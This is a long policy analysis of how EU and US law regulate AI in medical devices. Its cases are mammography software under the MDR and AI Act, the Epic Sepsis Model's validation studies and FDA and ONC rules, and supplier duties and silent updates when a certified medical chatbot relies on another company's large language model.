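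The proposed move to Section B may still succeed. The health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned about exemptions from the AI Act. Together, the report and the warning suggest the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it.

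The Council's position is harder to judge. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomes progress in the reform but warns of fewer independent checks and lower AI safety requirements. This is an opponent's description and could refer to a full move out of Section A or to smaller reductions within it. A full move would reverse what the Council insisted on in May. Devices remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

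The industry's case starts with existing problems in the MDR. MedTech Europe (2026) describes slow and unpredictable assessments, high administrative costs and interpretations that differ between countries. Adding a second law could worsen the delays and harm patients. If new mammography software finds cancers that radiologists miss, each month of waiting for approval means a later diagnosis for some women. A single law would also settle questions such as which retraining needs approval. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a November 2026 conference also called for a more streamlined framework.

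Many of these problems come from the MDR, though, so moving the AI rules would not solve them. Member states are already discussing more direct remedies. In June, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded general support for better coordinated oversight of notified bodies, along with concerns about its cost.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) wants devices to stay where they are. It points out that Article 8(2) already lets manufacturers combine their paperwork and that official guidance exists, and it would prefer more guidance to another change in the law. The argument is sensible on cost as well as safety, because companies have spent two years preparing for rules that legislators might now replace.

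TÜV-Verband, an association of testing organisations, asks in the subtitle of *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (in translation) whether legislators want to demand AI tests while deleting the AI rules. A notified body can test a detector's data properly only if some rule defines what the data must achieve. TÜV-Verband's members have a financial interest in keeping assessments, but the association also suggests a compromise in which manufacturers with a proven record of quality would face less testing and lower costs. Notified bodies must also decide by January 2028 whether to hire AI specialists for work that might disappear.

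For patients, the most important question is what would replace the AI Act's duties. After a move to Section B, the Commission would have to write the technical requirements into device law, as it must now do for machinery, and until it did so the MDR's weaker rules on training data and logs would stand alone. Two other provisions would also be hard to replace:

- **Article 26** sets the hospital's duties as deployer, whereas the MDR mostly regulates manufacturers.
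- **Article 4a** lets providers process data on ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions. It is not among the provisions that apply to Section B products, so a manufacturer could lose the clearest legal basis for checking whether its software works equally well for everyone.

Gilbert, an expert interviewed by Medical Device Network, welcomed the idea of putting the AI rules into the MDR, but with one "major caveat", that nobody knew when or whether it would happen. That uncertainty is the best reason to reject the move as it stands. The duplication takes manufacturers time and money, but Articles 8(2), 43(3) and 2(13) can remove much of it while keeping the protection. A move to Section B would be easier to defend if it took effect only once equivalent rules for manufacturers and hospitals were in force.

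### Software that no notified body sees

Even in Section A, the AI Act's product route does not cover software in the lowest class. AI in a device that needs no notified body is not high-risk under Article 6(1), however it was trained. Some of this software may still be high-risk because of its use, since a separate list in the Act includes emergency patient triage. For the rest, the manufacturer assesses its own product under the MDR and has none of the AI Act's duties on data, logs or oversight.

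This gap is fairly small today because Rule 11 puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would widen it by lowering the class of some software. For example, an app that uses photographs to assess mild acne might fall from class IIa to class I. It would then lose both the notified body's review under the MDR and its high-risk status under the AI Act. Moving devices to Section B would not prevent this, because Article 6(1) would still decide which systems are high-risk.

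The mammography software would almost certainly stay above class I because cancer is so serious. A drop from class IIb to IIa would not change its status under the AI Act. Legislators could keep devices from losing both notified body review and high-risk status by allowing a device to count as high-risk AI even if the MDR no longer required a notified body.

The MDR also lets hospitals build their own software under certain conditions, one of which is that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. MDCG confirms that such software is not high-risk under the AI Act because no notified body assesses it. A hospital could therefore train a cancer detector on its own scans and use it on thousands of women without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, while a company selling a similar detector would have to meet them all. MDCG recognises the "inherent possible risks" and promises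 more guidance.

### Different results for different patients

Both laws call for representative data, but neither sets a minimum performance for each patient group. For example, a manufacturer might test the mammography software on 1,000 cancers and aim to find 90 per cent of them overall.

| Group | Cancers in the test | Cancers found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 900 | 828 | 92% |
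| Minority group | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Total | 1,000 | 902 | 90.2% |

The software meets its target even though it misses more than a quarter of the cancers in the minority group. The AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for such bias and take appropriate measures. It also requires the instructions to describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate". The Act does not specify how large a difference is acceptable, so the manufacturer and the notified body have to decide.

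Manufacturers may not have enough data to measure how well the software detects cancer in each group. If the test included only ten cancers from a minority group and the software found eight, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 100 cancers from one group means screening almost 17,000 of its members. Small manufacturers will struggle to do that alone, so sharing test data between companies and hospitals may be the only realistic solution. Until then, manufacturers should state in the instructions when they have too little evidence for a group, so that a hospital serving many such patients can run its own check.

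### Use outside the stated purpose

The manufacturer's evidence covers only the software's stated purpose. A hospital short of radiologists might start letting the software clear scans by itself, so that a radiologist looks only at those it has marked. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the software misses ten of every 100 cancers and radiologists who check every scan catch five of those. When radiologists check every scan, as the manufacturer intended, they and the software together miss five. If the same software clears scans by itself, they miss at least ten.

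The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act both require the manufacturer to consider foreseeable misuse. If a hospital is short of staff, it is easy to foresee that it might rely on the software to clear scans that no doctor has read. The manufacturer can warn against this in the instructions or design the software so that it never labels a scan as clear. But the MDR largely leaves how doctors and hospitals use a device to national law and professional rules, which vary between countries.

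Article 26 of the AI Act will fill part of the gap by requiring hospitals to use high-risk systems according to the instructions. But it doesn't apply until August 2028, and the exemption for older models covers the hospitals that use them as well as their manufacturers. If devices move to Section B, Article 26 won't apply at all. Both laws transfer the manufacturer's duties in some cases, but neither was written for informal changes of routine, so it is unclear whether a hospital that gives the software a new purpose takes on those duties. A hospital that wants the software to clear scans alone should therefore first ask the manufacturer for evidence on that use, and have a radiologist review every scan until it has that evidence.

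## A hospital sepsis alarm in the United States: software outside device regulation

An American hospital can run a machine-learning alarm on every inpatient even if no regulator has tested the alarm. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells the record software that many large US hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high enough score alerts the staff.

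Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites estimates of 1.7 million adult sepsis hospitalisations a year in the United States and a 4 per cent rise in mortality for each hour treatment is delayed. A good alarm could therefore save many lives, but a poor one misses patients and interrupts nurses with so many false alerts that they may stop responding.

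### What the first large validation found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021) checked the model on every adult hospitalisation at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. They compared the scores before the onset of sepsis with each patient's outcome. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

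| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 38,455 |
| Hospitalisations with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Hospitalisations with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases without one | 1,709 (67%) |
| Alerts that were right | 12% |

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients the alarm flagged. It flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

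The researchers also calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, but the researchers measured 0.63 at Michigan.

Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the alarm on. The objection is fair for the alerts, because a hospital can lower the threshold to miss fewer cases or raise it to get fewer false alarms. But the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so raising it above 0.63 would have required a better model.

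Part of the trouble was that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that follows the order is correct but useless. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this at Michigan by excluding scores recorded after doctors had begun to act. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model did better elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across the external validations.

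### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis alarm in November 2022. The first version was a weighted sum of patient data, with the same weights at every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version of Epic's model through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right.

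To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed. They excluded some cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and some patients already have sepsis by then. The third row below includes those cases, assuming the alarm catches none of them.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
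|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Cases excluded for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

At Michigan, these figures mean that the model flagged about 50 patients a day, of whom about seven had sepsis. The top row matters most for regulation because if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more patients, and the software would not have alerted the staff to the problem. A hospital can find the right threshold only by testing the model on its own patients.

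The results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The alarm was live, so it may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. This effect is unlikely to be large, because the researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch. They did not measure whether fewer patients died. All four systems had retrained the model first, so the study gives no evidence about hospitals that don't retrain it.

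According to Wong and colleagues, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version nearly three years after its replacement came out.

### When decision support is not a device

Before 2018, nobody was required to look for the weakness. Congress had just exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published only a draft interpretation of the exemption. Federal certification of health record software did not cover the accuracy of predictions. Hospitals were under pressure to screen for sepsis but did not have to test the tools they used.

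The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, it sets four conditions, and software must meet them all:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
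2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The EU lets makers of its lowest class of medical software assess their own products. The US exemption goes further, because software that meets its conditions does not count as a device.

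A sepsis model that reads ordinary records plausibly meets the second condition and, if the law is read literally, the third. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because a series of heart-rate readings may count as a pattern. The fourth is the hardest to meet. A clinician could follow the first version's weighted sum if Epic showed them the weights, but nobody can work through hundreds of decision trees at a bedside.

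### The FDA's readings of 2022 and 2026

In its final guidance of September 2022, the FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly. Software failed the condition if it produced a risk score for a specific disease or supported a decision that had to be made quickly. The FDA's examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a health professional. Under that interpretation, Epic's alarm was a device. Epic released the second version about two months later, and it spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review.

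This was possible because guidance does not bind companies. The law mentions neither alarms nor urgency, so a vendor could argue that the FDA had added its own condition. To settle the question, the agency would have to take action against a product and, if the vendor contested it, win in court.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. The new text relaxes the treatment of software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It also no longer treats urgency as disqualifying under the third condition.

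Commentators disagree about what the removal means. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that it widens the range of software that escapes device status. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says this is wrong for time-critical software, because several of the FDA's examples still treat such software as a device. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* agrees with Hardian Health, and a summary by the training organisation CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also finds no fundamental shift.

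For an alarm, the examples are better evidence than the deletion because they address alarms directly. Other uses of the same score are less clear.

| How the hospital uses the software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A high score interrupts a nurse | Device | Device, going by the examples |
| Doctors see the scores on a list during the morning round | Device, because the score is specific to one disease | Arguable, since specific outputs still disqualify software but urgency no longer does so by itself |
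| Doctors see treatment options from a sepsis guideline | Not a device if they can review the basis | Same |

The FDA judges a product mainly by the purpose the vendor intends for it. A vendor could therefore describe its product as a sepsis score for the morning patient list and leave hospitals to set up the alert. It would then be unclear who is responsible for turning the list into an alarm.

### A sepsis tool that the FDA did review

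In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including two blood markers of infection and inflammation, to place patients whose doctors already suspect an infection into one of four risk groups.

Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, reported an AUROC of 0.81 in 698 patients from hospitals that had not contributed to the tool's development. That is no better than the figures for Epic's second version, but the results are hard to compare because sepsis is harder to tell from other suspected infections than from unrelated conditions.

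FDA review made Prenosis show its evidence to someone outside the company before selling the product, and specify which patients the product was for. It did not produce an obviously more accurate tool. Prenosis must also report deaths and serious injuries that the software may have caused, and get the FDA's agreement before making major changes. If Epic had gone through the same process in 2018, a reviewer could have asked why antibiotic orders were among the predictors.

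### The label for predictive tools

The other federal regime is the certification of health record software by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. It is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) describes the certificate as a sign that the technology is "secure and functional", but the certificate has never been evidence that an alarm detects sepsis.

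ONC came closest to covering this with HTI-1, a rule it adopted in December 2023. The rule applied to software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition did not depend on the tool's risk or intended use. The rule therefore avoided the argument about whether a sepsis score is an alarm or a list.

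From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with certified software. These included who paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how the developer had validated it, and how well it performed. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. But the rule set no minimum accuracy and did not require hospitals to read the information.

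In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove these duties, and its final rule, HTI-5, does so. The rule came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. It drops only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 ONC had proposed, but still abolishes the label. It also removes the duties to manage risks and to update the information, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

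According to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that the cost of producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of those who commented on the label opposed its removal. Some argued that its main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, rather than doctors.

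That answers ONC's first reason well. The third reason is more serious because it leaves a gap where one regime relies on another. ONC leaves safety to the FDA, but Congress has put much decision-support software outside the FDA's authority. Even though the FDA's guidance treats a sepsis alarm as a device, hundreds of hospitals use a product that the agency has not reviewed.

### Who has to check the alarm?

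| Regime | What the vendor must do | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, if the software is a device | Show evidence before sale, run a quality system and report serious harm | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device |
| FDA, if the software is exempt | Let clinicians review the basis for recommendations | Nothing |
| Certification until 27 December 2026 | Provide the 31 facts and manage risks | Nothing |
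| Certification from 28 December 2026 | Neither of these | Nothing |
| Federal rule against discrimination | Nothing directly | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools |

Nothing in the table requires anyone to measure how many sepsis cases the alarm misses at a particular hospital. The last row comes closest, but it covers only discrimination, and an alarm that misses two thirds of sepsis patients in every ethnic group does not discriminate between those groups.

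Checking the software therefore falls to hospitals, and many do not do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and only 44 per cent had checked them for bias.

Small hospitals may have too few sepsis cases to test the alarm alone, just as the makers of mammography software have too few cases from minority groups. If a hospital has 30 sepsis cases a year and the alarm catches 18, the true detection rate could be from about 42 to 78 per cent. Such hospitals would have to pool their results or rely on those of a larger neighbour, whose patients may be quite different.

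Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital that needs the record software anyway has much less bargaining power. A federal rule gave such hospitals the same information for free.

### Do lighter rules help patients sooner?

The argument for lighter rules is that sepsis kills quickly and regulatory review is slow. Epic's alarm reached hospitals six years before the FDA authorised ImmunoScore, and Epic replaced its alarm with a much better version after four years. Full device regulation might also have slowed the local retraining that the second version offers, although Congress has since allowed manufacturers to get planned changes approved in advance.

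A randomised trial supports the first version. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports on 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department who were assigned either to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the warning group spent more days alive and out of hospital. Involving pharmacists contributed to this result, since it made someone responsible for acting on each warning.

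The trial ran from August to December 2019, overlapping with the Michigan study's data collection. That year, the same model helped patients in MetroHealth's emergency department but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases among Michigan's inpatients. Fast access to the alarm was valuable at MetroHealth because researchers there tested its effects. A hospital that turned it on without testing it could not tell whether its results were like MetroHealth's or Michigan's.

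The evidence also suggests that the market does not correct mistakes quickly. No large independent study appeared until 2021, and more than 100 organisations were still running the old version four years later. If the alarm had gone through device regulation, the FDA could have pressed for a recall or a warning.

Speed is an even weaker argument for abolishing the label. Vendors did not need approval of the label's contents before release, so it delayed tools only by the time it took to write. ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, including its removal of other criteria. However, a label would not have exposed the problem in 2018, because it would have carried Epic's own figure of 0.76 to 0.83.

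A more useful requirement would be a silent trial. For the first few months, the software would calculate scores without showing them to staff, and the hospital would compare them with its sepsis cases before choosing a threshold. A hospital replacing an existing alarm could keep using it while the new version ran silently. The trial would delay the benefits of a good alarm by those months, a serious drawback when an hour matters in treating sepsis. Regulators could shorten the delay by letting hospitals with similar patients share one trial and by requiring vendors to build the comparison into the software.

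## A general-purpose model inside a medical product: what the supplier must tell the manufacturer

Epic built its own sepsis alarm, so it could have examined every part of the model. Some newer medical products contain another company's large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model trained on vast amounts of text and sold for anything from drafting emails to answering doctors' questions. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's safety, but usually can't inspect the model's training data or control when the supplier changes the model.

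One such product is Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for health professionals. When a doctor asks about a diagnosis or treatment, the software searches a database of guidelines and studies, and an LLM writes an answer with references. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed as a class IIb medical device, the first tool of its kind in the EU. VDE, a German technology association, helped its manufacturer get the certificate.

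The company has not disclosed which model its chatbot uses, according to Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*. They cite a report that it is based on GPT-4. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the model "ChatGPT4.0", although ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, not a model. The tests used to support the certificate were not public either.

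Kirschner and colleagues therefore ran their own test in June 2025, with 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines. Prof. Valmed answered 76.2 per cent correctly, 14.6 per cent inaccurately and 6.9 per cent wrongly. It refused to answer the other three questions, all about brain death. It did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models and configurations tested, and significantly worse than one. The questions were already public, so they may have been in the model's training data. Still, the results do not suggest that a certified product is more accurate than good uncertified ones.

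### Software of unknown provenance

Manufacturers of medical devices have long used other companies' software. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls it "software of unknown provenance" if it was not written for a medical device or its development records are missing. A commercial database program is a typical example. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must:

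1. Record the software's name, supplier and exact version.
2. Specify what the device needs the software to do, and what the software needs in order to run.
3. Check the supplier's published list of known bugs, if there is one.
4. Have a procedure for evaluating upgrades and fixes.

An LLM that runs on the supplier's servers is harder for the manufacturer to document and evaluate. The supplier may change the model without changing its name. Nobody can fully specify a requirement such as "answer any question about neurology". The supplier can describe typical failures, such as invented references, but can't list every question that the model gets wrong. If the supplier upgrades the model without asking, the manufacturer can't evaluate the new version before it goes into use.

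Suppliers have more to do under ISO 26262, the car standard on malfunctions. When a supplier develops a component without a particular vehicle in mind, called a "safety element out of context", it assumes certain safety requirements and conditions, designs the component to meet them, and gives carmakers a list of these assumptions. For example, a chip maker might assume that the car will switch to a backup within 50 milliseconds of an error signal. The carmaker must check that this is true of its car. If it isn't, someone has to change the design.

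ISO 26262 doesn't apply to medical devices, but model suppliers could adopt the same practice. A supplier might state that it has tested the model on questions about drug doses only in English, only for adults, and only with a clinician checking each answer. A company making a German-language product for children's wards would then know which tests it still had to run.

### Article 25 after the July 2026 amendment

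Neither standard gives a medical manufacturer a right to information from its supplier. From 2 August 2028, Article 25 of the AI Act will give manufacturers of high-risk medical devices such rights, which will depend on what they bought. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the changes marked.

*A finished AI system.* If a manufacturer turns a general chatbot into a high-risk medical product, it becomes the provider of that product, and the chatbot's maker no longer counts as its provider. Under Article 25(2), the maker must cooperate closely with the manufacturer. The European Union has now specified that this includes, where relevant:

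- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If the manufacturer builds its own system with a bought-in model as a component, Article 25(4) requires the manufacturer and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act. This rule would probably cover Prof. Valmed, because VDE describes it as software that a partner developed for the company, with an LLM as one part.

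Article 25(4) does not specify what the agreement must contain beyond referring to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) sees advantages in this flexibility but warns that suppliers may refuse to serve makers of high-risk products if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. CERRE's members include Microsoft, which sells access to models, so the paper may give suppliers' concerns extra weight. Even so, a small manufacturer would have little bargaining power against a large supplier. The Commission's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but they would be voluntary.

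The July 2026 amendment also added fines for breaching Article 25(2) or 25(4). The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). Article 25(4) binds both the manufacturer and the supplier, so a manufacturer could in principle be fined for lacking an agreement that its supplier refused to sign.

Device law is unlikely to give enough protection for the Commission to limit Article 25 under Article 2(13). The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to control their suppliers but doesn't require suppliers to tell manufacturers anything.

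### The exit for suppliers

Article 25(2) does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The supplier does not have to enforce the ban, and the article makes no exception for a supplier that knows its customer makes medical devices.

Some exit of this kind is justified, because a company that sells a writing assistant should not have to help everyone who wants to turn it into a medical device. Schnurr similarly warns that, under Article 25(4), duties meant for high-risk products could become general requirements for anyone who supplies AI. But as the exit is drafted, a supplier could sell to a medical manufacturer and still owe it no cooperation under Article 25(2).

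Read literally, the exit cancels only the duties in Article 25(2). Article 25(4) also covers suppliers of complete AI systems and has no such exit, so the supplier would still have to make a written agreement. The exit could still remove the manufacturer's automatic right to help, because Article 25(2) requires that help without a contract, while Article 25(4) leaves the details to negotiation. That is a possible reply to a supplier who objects that the exit is almost pointless if it owes much the same help under Article 25(4).

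That duty may be of little use if the supplier's terms forbid the product. A manufacturer that went ahead anyway would breach the contract, and the supplier could cut off access to the model while hospitals were using it. The sensible choice would be to find another supplier before starting development.

### What the duties on general-purpose models add

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025 (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Those whose models were already on the market, such as GPT-4, have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, even where the exception in Article 25(2) applies.

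| What the manufacturer needs | Article 25(2), if the exit does not apply | Article 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about training data | Enough documentation to assess compliance | The type and origin of the data and how the provider selected them |
| Known weaknesses | Known limitations and failure modes | Enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations |
| Access for testing | Targeted technical access | No special access |
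| Help with the conformity assessment | Yes | Only through the documentation |
| Warning of updates | Not mentioned | Up-to-date documentation, but no advance warning |

Article 53 therefore closes only part of the gap. The manufacturer would learn roughly what kind of text the model was trained on, but could not check whether that text included outdated dosing advice.

A notified body can demand training data that the manufacturer has never had, which could be a serious problem at certification. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model's original training data count as the device's training data for this purpose. If they do, a manufacturer whose supplier won't help might not get a certificate, however well its product performs. Otherwise, nobody has to check the data behind most of the model's behaviour against the EU AI Act's quality rules for high-risk systems.

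If a national authority investigating a high-risk system can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. Manufacturers have no equivalent procedure, even when they need the information to prevent an accident.

### Cloud companies and open models

Many manufacturers would rent a model through a cloud company that hosts models from several developers. Schnurr points out that the manufacturer may then have a contract with the cloud company but none with the developer. The cloud company can sign the written agreement, but it may not know how the developer trained the model or when the next version is due. CERRE (2025) says the Act "barely contemplates" these intermediaries.

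The new fines may also not apply to cloud companies that only host someone else's model. The amendment refers to "providers and operators", terms that the Act defines by listing particular roles. A developer of a general-purpose model is a provider, but a host may not fit any of the roles. A manufacturer should therefore ask its cloud company to obtain from the developer the same promises that the cloud company makes to the manufacturer.

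Online services create a similar problem. If a medical chatbot searches the web to answer a question, the results affect its answer, but the search company may not know that a medical product is using them. Schnurr notes that free access does not make such a service open source, so the exception in Article 25(4) probably wouldn't cover it.

That exception covers tools, services, processes and components that third parties make publicly available under a free and open-source licence. For example, a volunteer who publishes a program for splitting documents into paragraphs doesn't need an agreement with every medical company that uses it. But the exception does not cover general-purpose models, even open-source ones.

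Article 53, by contrast, exempts developers of open-source models from the duty to provide documentation, unless the model belongs to the most capable class, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". A manufacturer that downloads an open-source model outside that class therefore needs a written agreement with a developer who may never have heard of the manufacturer and doesn't owe it the standard documentation.

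An open model has one big safety advantage. The manufacturer can keep its own copy, so nobody else can change the model after certification.

### A silent update

Suppose a company gets a certificate for a chatbot that advises doctors on drug doses. The model behind it runs on the supplier's servers, and the supplier later replaces that model with a newer version under the same name. The old version usually reminded doctors to reduce certain doses for patients with poor kidney function, but the new one often doesn't. The share of correct answers falls from 90 to 85 per cent. If doctors ask 2,000 questions a day, they get 100 more wrong answers a day.

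The manufacturer is mainly responsible for noticing a model update, because the MDR and the AI Act both require it to monitor the product in use. But the update changes neither the manufacturer's own code nor the model name in its records, so its IEC 62304 file still looks correct. Hospitals must monitor the product too, but a doctor who sees one wrong answer can't tell whether it comes from an update. The supplier knows about the update, but neither Article 25(2) nor Article 53 of the AI Act expressly requires it to warn the manufacturer, so the written agreement should require this.

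The manufacturer could also test the chatbot regularly, but a small test could miss a small decline. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the chatbot's score from 90 to 85 per cent, it would need about 680 questions before the update and another 680 after it. With 130 questions each time, the size of the neurology test, the score would have to fall by about 13 percentage points to give the same chance of detection. Using the same questions each time would reduce the number needed, but answers can vary even without an update. When Kirschner and colleagues asked Prof. Valmed each question four times, the quality of its answers varied for 17 of the 130 questions.

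Suppose a pharmacist spots a dangerous dose before the patient takes it. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, so it doesn't cover this near miss. The MDR does, because its definition includes incidents that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. The fall in accuracy also counts as a deterioration in performance, so the manufacturer can't easily dismiss the error as one of the expected 10 per cent. The manufacturer must normally report the incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it.

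Under Article 26, a hospital must immediately inform the manufacturer and then the authorities if a patient is seriously harmed. It must also stop using the product and report the risk if it has reason to think the product is dangerous even when doctors follow the instructions.

The supplier must report serious incidents only if its model belongs to the systemic-risk class, and it reports them to the AI Office. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that these models have a separate reporting template. This duty does not require the supplier to tell every manufacturer that uses the model. One manufacturer could therefore discover the missing kidney warnings while another manufacturer's product, using the same model, continued to give dangerous advice.

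### Does the update need a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Schnurr considers a similar case, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model in a recruitment tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. He concludes that whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the change.

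The dosing chatbot would probably need a new assessment, because its manufacturer had not planned the update and the fall in accuracy affects a requirement of the Act. The Act's exception for systems that keep learning after sale does not apply here, because it covers only changes that the provider determined in advance, and the manufacturer knew nothing about the update.

The manufacturer could have prepared for updates in general by including in the original assessment a set of tests that every new version must pass. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. But a notified body might reject an open-ended plan, because a new version could pass every test and still give worse answers to questions the tests don't include. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr recommends that they include examples of changes that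 do and don't qualify.

According to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer assessing a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This can save a lot of work with a mechanical device, but when the modification is a new LLM, it is hard to show that any type of answer is unaffected.

The MDR creates a more immediate problem. The manufacturer could not ask the notified body to approve a change it didn't know about, so doctors were using an unapproved version. Once the manufacturer finds out, it should restore the old version, if the supplier still offers it, or suspend the product.

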